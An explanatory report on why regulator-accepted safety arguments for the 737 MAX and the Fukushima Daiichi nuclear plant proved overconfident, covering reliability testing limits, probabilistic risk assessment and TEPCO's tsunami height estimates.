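# Safety assurance methods that regulators accepted and accidents later showed to be overconfident

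## How a safety argument becomes an accepted one

Nuclear reactors and airliners may operate only after a regulator accepts an argument that serious accidents will be very rare. Regulators had accepted such arguments for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted after an earthquake and tsunami struck in March 2011. They had also accepted them for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

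An assurance method is a procedure for producing evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. A regulator accepts the method, or a particular argument made with it, by deciding that it is sufficient for a licence or certificate. An argument is overconfident when it gives a lower risk, or a narrower uncertainty, than the knowledge available at the time supported. Almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards, but an argument was overconfident only if people could have done better with what they knew then.

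### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A manufacturer can learn how often a brake light fails by running a few thousand until some burn out, but this method can't measure the rate of a failure that should happen less than once in a billion hours.

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the run must last about 3/λ hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. In Hanley's medical version, if none of n patients suffers a complication, its probability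 is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence.

For a failure rate limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), raising the confidence to 99% raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.6.

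In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated in 1993 how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also tried to shorten the testing by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

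Even a long enough run would prove less than it seems to. Ladkin writes that the arithmetic applies only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs, observers catch every failure, and the likelihood of failure stays constant. These conditions are easy to break without noticing. In one case Ladkin describes, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Testing with good reception would not have revealed that weakness, however long it continued. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only relatively modest claims about software reliability can be scientifically justified.

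Engineers get around the limits of testing by testing parts and combining the results in a model. Downer (2017) explains the logic in *The Aviation Paradox*, a study of how regulators come to trust complex machines. If a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and a second identical component can do its job, the calculated chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million. Tests can support the first figure, but the second comes from multiplication, which is valid only if the two components fail independently. Downer's example is a jetliner's engines, which give it a spare if one fails. But a flock of birds that hits one engine may well hit the other. A claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore rests largely on models and assumptions applied to test data.

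### From a list of hazards to a licence

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the traditional safety process into eight steps, from describing the environment to deciding whether to let the system operate. In outline, analysts in both industries list the hazards, model them, arrive at a number or an argument, and compare it with a criterion. The regulator then decides on the licence.

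The hazard list comes first because later steps cannot make up for a hazard it omits. Nuclear analysts distinguish internal events, which start in the plant's own equipment, from external hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Aircraft manufacturers carry out a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function can fail and ranks the failures by severity.

External hazards are especially difficult because a larger earthquake than the one on the list is always conceivable. Regulators therefore fix a design basis, the set of conditions (a maximum tsunami height, for example) that a plant must be built to withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such conditions as justified worst cases that bound an otherwise endless set of possibilities, and they acknowledge how uncertain any judgment about "credible" events must be. The safety argument depends heavily on that judgment. Once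 the parties agree on a tsunami height, engineers can use ordinary calculations to show that the plant survives it, and those calculations can be correct even if the height is wrong.

Analysts usually model reactor accidents with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). It calculates accident frequency from chains of events in which equipment or human failures follow an initiating event. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in twenty years, its backup generators all fail to start one time in a thousand, and the crew fails one time in ten to restore power before the core overheats. Multiplying these figures gives the frequency of that chain, 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Adding the frequencies of all the chains that the analysts have identified gives the core damage frequency, the calculated number of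 core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. If a flood can cut the grid connection and disable the generators together, the generators' probability of failure rises from one in a thousand to nearly one, and the chain becomes far more likely.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) explains that core damage is only the first of three levels of analysis. Level 2 estimates how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and the environment. Most operating power reactors in the countries surveyed have Level 1 and Level 2 analyses, but Level 3 is less common.

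In some industries and countries, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to support judgments of both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. When the claimed failure rate is very low, most of the remaining risk can come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose an argument puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour and its reviewers are 95% confident that it is right. If the true rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour if the argument were wrong, they should expect an overall rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times the calculated figure.

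The next step is to apply a criterion. For existing reactors, this is commonly 10⁻⁴ core damage events per reactor-year, or one in ten thousand years of operation, and for new designs it is often 10⁻⁵. Gordon and colleagues found that criteria vary widely around these values. The Netherlands sets a limit of 10⁻⁶ for both old and new plants, while regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. In the United States and Japan, 10⁻⁴ is an objective, so a plant that exceeds it does not automatically lose its licence.

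In aviation, the permitted frequency of a failure depends on its severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out this scheme in its guidance on large airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (current edition 2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
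| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, while working on standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures combined. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. An aircraft with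 a thousand such possible failures could meet the limit on every one and still exceed the original ceiling tenfold. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It defends the value by citing acceptable safety in service, and it warns that the figure is not a target for the overall accident rate.

Neither industry treats the number as enough. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable". It also asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data, and to build in extra caution where they cannot validate an assumption the result depends on.

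The legal standard for American reactors is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, explains that operators have met it mainly by complying with prescriptive rules on siting, design, construction and operation. A 2000 policy paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces an instruction to staff to apply safety goals generically, not to decisions on particular licences. Japan before 2011 relied even more on fixed rules. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a long reluctance to bring probabilistic risk assessment into mandatory regulation, and a belief that compliance with the rules amounted to absolute safety. A regulator that grants a licence has thus usually accepted a combination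 of calculations, design rules and expert judgments, and an error in any of them can matter.

### Four explanations for a failed argument

An accident after acceptance has four possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The method may be unsound, meaning that it gives wrong answers even when applied carefully to good data. For instance, it may multiply the probabilities of failures that share a cause as if they were independent. To show that a method is unsound, investigators need a record that covers many systems. If independent teams apply the method competently at many plants and the calculated failure rates are consistently too low, one team's mistakes cannot explain the error.

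Analysts may instead apply a sound method with too narrow a scope or with bad inputs. The best evidence of this comes from comparing the analysis with the data and warnings that the analysts had or could have obtained. The diagnosis fits if the accident followed a path that the analysis left out, or depended on a value that evidence at the time contradicted. Correcting the fault with what was known then must also make the result fail the acceptance criterion. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that modern aircraft fail in roughly this way. They know of no accident caused by a failure to check that the finished system met its safety requirements. They attribute all of the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards properly, and they call the MCAS crashes a typical but egregious example. But if a method routinely lets analysts omit the same kind of hazard, at some point the omission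 becomes a defect of the method.

Falsified evidence is a separate problem because the calculation may be correct and complete for the data used. Investigators can detect it by comparing the applicant's submission with the raw records, repeating measurements, or hearing from a witness. It differs from bad inputs in intent, which is often hard to establish. Zheng and colleagues warn of cases in between, in which a strict numerical target such as 10⁻⁶ could lead operators to tailor their risk assessments, "consciously or unconsciously", until the result passes.

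The remaining possibility is that the argument was right and a rare event, such as one with a probability of one in ten thousand per year, happened anyway. This explanation is convincing when the analysis included the accident path and gave it a probability that the evidence supported at the time, and when similar estimates have broadly matched experience.

How strongly one accident counts against a safety argument depends on the accident frequency claimed and the operating time accumulated. If 400 similar reactors run for 25 years, they accumulate 10,000 reactor-years. At a true core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, one accident is expected and the chance of at least one is 63%, so a single meltdown would be unremarkable. If the analysts had calculated 10⁻⁶ for every reactor, that figure would imply a chance of about 1%. The same meltdown would then be strong evidence that something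 in the calculation was wrong, though it would not show what was wrong or whether anyone could have known.

Concorde is a real case of the same problem. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and Downer concludes that the regulators were wrong about its safety. Downer also cites an estimate that a passenger would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, or a risk of about one in ten million per flight. At that risk, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would be about one in 200. The crash is therefore fairly strong evidence that the regulators were wrong, although weaker than it looks, since people single out Concorde partly because it crashed.

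Large numbers of nearly identical conventional jetliners fly so often that their service record can eventually confirm or refute the safety calculations. Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied for this. Judging whether an operator's safety analysis of a single plant was overconfident therefore depends mostly on the analysis itself and on what could have been known when the regulator accepted it.

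## What the Fukushima risk assessment counted and what it left out

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had probabilistic risk assessments for the reactors it ran at Fukushima Daiichi. In November 2010, four months before the tsunami, it reported that Unit 1 should suffer core damage about once in 26 million years.

### Calculating the risk of a blackout

The US National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix on Japanese and American practice, defines risk as a complete set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

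For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree. The tree forks at every safety function that could stop the accident, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. Many of the probabilities at the forks come from fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the faults that could cause it.

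An imaginary reactor with two diesel generators shows how the calculation works, using illustrative numbers. Each generator fails if it does not start (probability 0.01), stops running (0.007) or loses its cooling water (0.003). Any one of these faults is enough, so the fault tree adds their probabilities to get about 0.02. The reactor loses its own emergency power only if both generators fail, so the tree multiplies their failure probabilities to get 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

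The event tree starts with a loss of outside power, which has a frequency of 0.05 per year. The probability that both generators then fail is 0.0004, and the probability that the neighbouring reactor cannot supply power is 0.1. Multiplying the three numbers gives a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year for a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power.

The core can survive a blackout because the reactor has a pump driven by its own steam, which needs only batteries for its controls. In 95% of blackouts this pump works for eight hours, and the crew fails to restore power in that time with probability 0.1. In the other 5% the pump fails at once, and the crew has half an hour to restore power and fails with probability 0.5. The two sequences have frequencies of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or once in about four million years.

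Squaring 0.02 assumes that the generators fail independently. Analysts usually also allow for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components together. If 5% of generator failures had a cause that disables both machines, such as a batch of bad fuel, the chance of losing both would rise from 0.0004 to about 0.0014. Even so, the overall risk still looks low.

A flood is different because it can disable all of these systems at once. Suppose that once in a thousand years a flood cuts off outside power and submerges both generators, the batteries and the neighbouring reactor's equipment.

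| Step in the illustrative event tree | Ordinary loss of outside power | Flood that reaches all the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event, per year | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Both generators fail | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Neighbouring reactor cannot lend power | 0.1 | 1 |
| Blackout leads to core damage | 0.12 | 1 |
| Core damage frequency, per year | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻³ |

The flood happens fifty times less often than an ordinary power cut but contributes about 4,000 times as much risk. Adding a third or fourth generator in the same basement would further reduce the calculated risk from ordinary power cuts but leave the risk from the flood unchanged.

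Woody Epstein, a risk analyst then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, applied this reasoning to the real accident within weeks. Epstein (2011) wrote in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* that the earthquake and tsunami together set the probabilities of losing outside power and the backup systems to 1. The core damage frequency can then be no lower than the frequency of the hazard itself. For the hazard frequency, Epstein used analysts' estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is nine times the usual limit of 10⁻⁴ for an existing reactor.

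The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the plant, and the diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later, and the generators of Units 1 to 4 stopped within four minutes of one another. TEPCO attributed the loss to flooded generators and power panels at every unit except Unit 6. Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), later examined one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems in detail and concluded that the tsunami had flooded it. Unit 5 survived by drawing power from Unit 6, so sharing power between neighbouring units did work when one of them still had power.

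### The figures TEPCO reported

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collected the plant's risk assessment results in a technical volume of its 2015 report on the accident. The results come from TEPCO's ten-yearly safety reviews of each reactor and cover accidents that begin while the reactor is running.

| Reactor | Date of review | Core damage frequency, per year | Share from station blackout |
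|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | November 2010 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% |
| Unit 2 | June 2001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 44% |
| Unit 3 | March 2006 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16% |
| Unit 4 | March 2008 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 25% |

The calculated frequency of core damage from a blackout at Unit 1 was 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or once in 400 million years. The total core damage frequencies for Units 1 to 3, the reactors whose cores melted, add up to about one accident in 3.7 million years. If the three reactors failed independently, the chance of all three melting in the same year would be about 5 × 10⁻²². Nobody published this figure, and it isn't credible, but it follows from treating each reactor in isolation.

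The National Academies give a higher figure for TEPCO's assessments, about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at full power. Their committee relied on discussions in Tokyo because nobody had translated the plant documents into English, so the IAEA's reactor-by-reactor figures are more reliable. The difference matters little here, since even 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times below the usual criterion.

Japanese law did not require these assessments, but the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did look at them. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) gave NISA technical support. In the early 2000s NISA reviewed calculations for eight representative plants and confirmed their validity. It later published an evaluation covering all the operating plants, and the utilities adjusted their models in response to its comments. For Unit 1's reactor type, the calculated frequency in this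 earlier round was 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, about seven times what TEPCO reported for Unit 1 in 2010.

### Why the numbers came out so low

The largest omission was in the list of initiating events. TEPCO's analysts counted only internal events, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. They left out earthquakes, tsunamis, and fires and floods that begin inside the plant. They counted a leaking pipe as a loss of coolant if it drained the reactor, but did not consider that the water might flood a generator room.

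The analysts also assessed one reactor at a time, and assumed that if Unit 1 lost power, it could draw on the unit next door. This is reasonable when an accident starts with a fault in one reactor, because the others are probably still working. But after an earthquake or a flood, the neighbouring unit is likely to have lost power too. The IAEA acknowledges that few operators anywhere modelled accidents at several reactors together, so TEPCO was following common practice.

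The analysts gave a 95% chance that outside power would return within thirty minutes. This alone cut the estimated frequency of longer blackouts by a factor of twenty. The estimate makes no sense after an earthquake has damaged substations and roads, though it may have been fair for a routine fault on a reliable grid. An IAEA mission that visited Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 reported that some of the plant's cooling had to wait until late March for power.

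Venting releases gas and steam from the containment vessel around the reactor. If pressure in the vessel stays too high, operators cannot reduce the pressure in the reactor enough for low-pressure pumps to inject water. The analysts also gave a low probability that the crew would fail to vent, 1.9 × 10⁻³ or about one failure in 500 attempts. The IAEA gives this value for Unit 6 in one passage and discusses it as a general weakness of the plant's assessments in another.

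Whatever its exact scope, the figure depended on working conditions that a blackout removes. The vent valves needed electricity and compressed air, and no procedure explained how to open them without power, air, lighting or instruments. In March 2011 workers had to operate valves by hand in the dark, near damaged reactors. The delay in venting also delayed water injection. A human-error probability based on calmer conditions was therefore too low for the kind of accident where venting mattered most.

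At least one omission made the plant look riskier than it was. The analysts gave no credit for pumping water into a reactor from fire engines, which crews did during the accident. TEPCO therefore did not choose every assumption to lower the estimated risk, but the omissions that lowered it had a far larger effect.

### Reasons for doubt before 2011

On 30 October 1991, an operator on patrol at Unit 1 found seawater coming up in the turbine building. A corroded cooling pipe was leaking about 20 cubic metres an hour, and the water entered a generator room through the door and cable openings. The operators shut the reactor down manually about half an hour later. The Science Council of Japan's *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), a study of tsunami precautions at the country's nuclear plants, records that the water partly flooded a generator shared by Units 1 and 2.

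The IAEA concludes from this leak that the frequency of floods reaching the generators, batteries and switchgear could not have been below 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Such a flood would probably have led to core damage. If so, the true core damage frequency for Unit 1 was at least 25,000 times the one TEPCO reported and at least ten times the IAEA's target for existing plants.

This estimate is a judgment, since the 1991 leak wetted one generator room and left the rest of the equipment working, but it is not extravagant. Unit 1 had been running for about twenty years, so one leak suggests a rate of about 0.05 per year. The rate of floods that reach all the equipment would be 10⁻³ per year if one leak in fifty grew that large. For TEPCO's figure of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ to be right, the proportion would have to be less than one in a million. Engineers at the plant drew up plans against internal flooding and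 fire in the late 1990s, but TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) admits that they lacked the capability to carry them out.

A second warning was how low TEPCO's core damage frequencies were. The IAEA found them at least two orders of magnitude below the worldwide average for similar boiling-water reactors. Some of the gap may have been real, because Japanese operators, unlike American ones, did not take safety equipment out of service for maintenance while a reactor was running. Some may have arisen because foreign assessments covered more hazards. But a hundredfold difference between similar reactors calls for an explanation, and nobody at TEPCO looked for one. In its 2013 plan, the company recalls comparing its plants with foreign reactors during the safety reviews and finding them no worse, which it took as reassurance.

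In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France, and water in the basements knocked out pumps and electrical equipment. In 2007 JNES studied for the regulator, NISA, what would happen if Japanese reactors suffered the same failures. It estimated the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage once the flood has happened. This was 1.5 × 10⁻³ for reactors of Unit 1's type and 3.5 × 10⁻², or about one in thirty, for the type used in Units 2 to 4.

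JNES got these results even though it assumed that outside power would return within 8 to 24 hours. It examined sixteen incidents, and for each of the other fifteen the probability was below 10⁻⁸. It named watertight doors as an effective remedy. Combining the IAEA's frequency of one flood in a thousand years with the JNES probabilities gives a core damage frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year for Unit 1 and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for Units 2 to 4. Those values meet the usual criterion of 10⁻⁴, but they are about forty times TEPCO's figure for Unit 1 and more than two hundred times its figures for the others.

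So not all the evidence available in 2007 indicated that the plant would fail its target. Much depended on how deep the water would be and how long the power would stay off. In 2006, NISA and JNES set up a study group that considered the worse case, in which water stood a metre above ground level at the site. TEPCO told the group that the power equipment would stop working. The group did not establish how often such a flood would occur, and TEPCO made no changes to the plant in response.

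### How the 1992 guidance set the scope

Much of this narrowness goes back to a May 1992 decision by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that set safety guidelines. Drawing on Level 1 assessments, which calculated the frequency of core damage, the commission declared that existing regulation sufficiently ensured the safety of Japanese reactors and that the risk was already low. It recommended extra measures for severe accidents, such as venting systems and power connections between units, but made them voluntary for operators.

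A revised version in October 1997 set out how operators should assess internal events, but the Commission did not ask them to assess fire, flooding, earthquakes or tsunamis. It had already announced its conclusion when it asked for the kind of calculation most likely to confirm it. When the utilities added the recommended measures and recalculated, the calculated frequency fell further, from 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year for the reactor type used in Units 2 to 4. The IAEA lists this apparent success as one source of the confidence in the plant's safety.

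In June 1993, a working group under the Commission similarly judged that a station blackout was improbable because Japan's grid and emergency generators were highly reliable. When the question of adding blackouts to the design guide came up, TEPCO and the Kansai Electric Power Company objected that this was "going too far".

In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost outside power and its emergency generators failed to start, the combination the working group had considered so unlikely. When the regulator inquired, TEPCO replied that good inspection and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely in Japan, and the regulator accepted the answer.

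The scope stayed narrow even as better methods appeared. In 2003 NISA decided that risk assessments lay outside the legal framework for licensing and left them to the operators' discretion. In 2006 it asked plant owners to assess earthquake risk, but TEPCO had not finished the assessment for Fukushima Daiichi by 2011. It might have revealed the flooding problem without any study of tsunamis. Seawater pipes ran through the turbine hall basement, and many were not built to a high safety grade. The IAEA reasons that strong shaking would probably have broken some of them, letting water flood the generators and switchgear.

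The low figures also influenced what TEPCO was willing to spend. Unit 6 had a newer electrical layout that kept its power systems further apart, making a common-cause failure, such as one from flooding, less likely. TEPCO did not rebuild the older units in the same way, partly because their risk assessments, which excluded floods, showed an acceptably low risk.

### Was the method sound but incomplete?

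Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can fairly argue that its logic was sound and that TEPCO and its regulators applied it too narrowly. An event tree can include a flood, as the example above shows, and the same multiplication then gives the correct answer. International standards recommended the wider scope before the accident, and the IAEA believes that a fuller assessment would have exposed the plant's weak points.

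The defence that the method was sound but applied too narrowly is convincing for flooding inside the plant. The method was available, the plant had already had a leak, and the equipment's position was known. The narrow scope led TEPCO to claim a far lower risk than its own knowledge supported.

Other omissions are harder to blame on one company's misuse of the method, because practitioners in several countries left out the same things. When Epstein asked fellow practitioners what their profession had overlooked, their answers included accidents at several reactors, an earthquake combined with a tsunami, and emergencies lasting more than 24 hours. Analysts generally modelled only the first 24 hours because they assumed that help would have arrived by then. American operators had assessments for every plant, but only a few covered external floods.

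The Fukushima assessment also had problems within its chosen scope, so "merely incomplete" is too generous a description of it, even if it describes event trees reasonably well. The venting figure was an input, and it was unrealistic for a plant without power. The IAEA also treats the very low totals as a sign of weak modelling of internal events, a problem separate from the missing hazards.

More specifically, TEPCO said it left tsunamis out because the uncertainties were large and there was no established method for assessing tsunami risk. The industry took the same position in 2010, when the power companies agreed to keep assessing only internal events. There was some truth in this. Japan had no guidelines for tsunami risk assessment before the accident, and the civil engineers' society had published only a draft method for estimating how often tsunamis of a given height would occur.

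The IAEA replies that analysts can calculate a risk despite large uncertainty. They routinely report a range and test how the answer changes with the assumptions. Nor did they need a sophisticated model of the damage, because JNES had already proposed a simple rule for tsunami studies that unprotected equipment stops working once the water reaches it. Since the generators, batteries and switchgear stood low in the turbine buildings, the core damage frequency would be roughly the frequency of a tsunami high enough to flood them.

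Leaving the tsunami out amounted to giving it a frequency of zero, which nobody could defend. Even if the analysts had known only that such a tsunami would come somewhere between once in a thousand and once in a hundred thousand years, the lowest frequency in that range, 10⁻⁵ per year, would have been more than 250 times the figure TEPCO gave for Unit 1.

TEPCO's own staff seem to have understood part of this. According to the company's 2013 plan, those responsible for reactor safety had expected external events to matter more than internal ones. But its safety designers believed they could not justify expensive protection within the company until reliable risk methods for such events were ready, so they waited. After the accident, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan began work on tsunami risk assessment in May 2011 and published a final report that December.

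In a rough calculation before 2011, whether Fukushima Daiichi met the 10⁻⁴ target would have depended on how often a tsunami would rise above the site. The plant would have missed the target by a factor of ten at one such tsunami in a thousand years, but met it at one in a hundred thousand. The tsunami method that Japanese utilities had been using since 2002 was deterministic, so it produced a design height for the wave but no frequency.

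## How the expected tsunami height was derived from past earthquakes

In 1966 the Japanese government licensed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi for a maximum tsunami of 3.122 metres. A tide gauge had recorded that level at Onahama, a port 50 km to the south, during the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. Engineers at the plant measure heights from a reference level at the same port, about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

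The site was originally a bluff about 30 m high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 m for Units 1 to 4 and 13 m for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps on a shelf at 4 m. According to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015), TEPCO lowered the ground to make it easier to pump cooling water and bring in heavy equipment, and to put the buildings closer to bedrock. The licence assumed a 3 m tsunami, so ground at 10 m seemed to leave a large margin.

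Engineers could not simulate a tsunami from fault movement until the mid-1970s, and TEPCO did not recalculate its expected tsunami height until 2002. That year, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* gave the industry a common procedure.

### The 2002 method

The society's tsunami subcommittee divided the sea floor into eight zones along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. It assigned each zone the largest earthquake on record there. These earthquakes dated from 1677 to 1978, with magnitudes from 7.7 to 8.6.

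The method represents each earthquake as a rectangular fault that slips by the same distance everywhere. The earthquake's size is its seismic moment, M₀ = μLWD, where μ is the rigidity of the rock, L and W are the length and width of the fault, and D is the slip. The magnitude M follows from log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5M + 9.1, with M₀ in newton metres.

For the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, the society used a fault 100 km long and 60 km wide with a slip of 2.3 m. With a rigidity of 5 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, the moment is 6.9 × 10²⁰ newton metres and the magnitude is about 7.8. For the 1896 earthquake off Sanriku, further north, the fault was 210 km by 50 km and the slip was 9.7 m. Its magnitude was 8.3, with five times the moment and four times the slip of the 1938 earthquake. The slip matters a great deal because it starts the tsunami by lifting the sea bed and the water above it. A computer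 model then calculates how the wave travels to the shore.

Engineers first test the model on past tsunamis. The average ratio of recorded to calculated heights must lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The engineers then vary the position, depth and angles of each fault within reasonable limits, run a simulation for every combination, and pick the one that gives the highest water level at the plant. Finally, they add the average high tide.

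The magnitude stayed at about the historical maximum. The subcommittee wrote that it allowed for uncertainty about magnitude only indirectly, by varying the other parameters. This was a weak substitute, because raising the magnitude by one unit multiplies the seismic moment by about 32 and, if the fault grows in proportion, more than triples the slip.

The subcommittee believed that the largest possible earthquake in each zone had already happened. It required the design height to exceed every recorded tsunami at the site, and found that its design heights were on average twice the historical ones. That margin may be generous on a coast where the record includes the worst earthquakes, but it only covers errors about the earthquakes in the record.

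TEPCO ran 145 simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest water level was 5.7 m, in a simulation of the 1938 earthquake with its magnitude rounded up from 7.9 to 8. This was higher than the shelf that held the seawater pumps, so TEPCO raised the pumps or their motors. The reactor buildings stood at 10 m and still appeared to be safe.

### The gap off Fukushima

The 5.7 m result depended on where TEPCO assumed large earthquakes would occur. Earthquakes along the trench had caused great tsunamis north of Fukushima in 1896 and 1933, and south of it in 1677. There was no record of a comparable earthquake directly off Fukushima, so the society's model included none there. The IAEA calls this assumption the key to every estimate TEPCO made with the standard method.

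The absence of large earthquakes from a region's record could mean that they do not happen there, or only that none has happened recently. The Japanese utilities relied on records covering a few hundred years. If a complete 400-year record contains no earthquakes of a given kind, the rule of three can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one in 130 years. An earthquake that happens on average once in a thousand years has a 67% chance of not appearing in such a record. Nuclear engineers usually want protection against events that happen once in 10,000 years.

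According to the IAEA, international practice in the 1970s was commonly to allow for short historical records by raising the largest recorded magnitude and assuming that the earthquake occurred at the point nearest the plant. The agency published this approach in a 1979 guide. Engineers could also look at similar trenches elsewhere around the Pacific, where Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960 and Alaska had one of 9.2 in 1964. The IAEA thinks that analysts could have assumed a magnitude above 9 for the Japan Trench on these grounds. Before 2011, however, most Japanese scientists thought that the trench could not produce an earthquake that large.

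The Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion made a more modest proposal in July 2002, five months after the society published its method. In a long-term assessment of the trench, it concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

TEPCO tested this idea in 2008. The headquarters had not specified a fault model, so TEPCO took the model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima, and otherwise followed the society's method. The calculated water height was 8.4 to 9.3 m in front of Units 1 to 4 and 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, where the ground stood at 10 m.

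| Year | Highest tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Tide gauge record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Civil engineers' method |
| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Earthquakes in the disaster plans of Ibaraki and Fukushima prefectures |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | Trial with an 1896-type earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2008 | 9.2 m | Trial with a model of the Jogan earthquake of 869 |
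| 2009 | 6.1 m | Civil engineers' method with new sea-floor and tide data |
| 2011 | 13.1 m at the shore, 15.5 m on the site | Observed |

The 15.7 m in the trial and the 15.5 m in the accident agree partly by luck. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured an area of roughly 500 km by 200 km, ten times the area in TEPCO's trial. In the trial, the water in front of Units 1 to 4 stayed below ground level, but the real tsunami was about 3 m above it. A sea wall built only where the trial showed flooding might therefore have failed in 2011. Watertight doors or generators on higher ground would have depended less on predicting the details of the wave correctly.

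TEPCO's management responded to the 2008 result by questioning the earthquake model and asking the civil engineers' society to review which earthquakes the utilities should assume. In 2009, TEPCO recalculated the height with the society's original earthquakes, obtained 6.1 m, and raised pumps again. It set up a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010 but took no interim measures against the greater height calculated in 2008. TEPCO's timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, lists the choice of earthquakes as still under consideration in March 2011.

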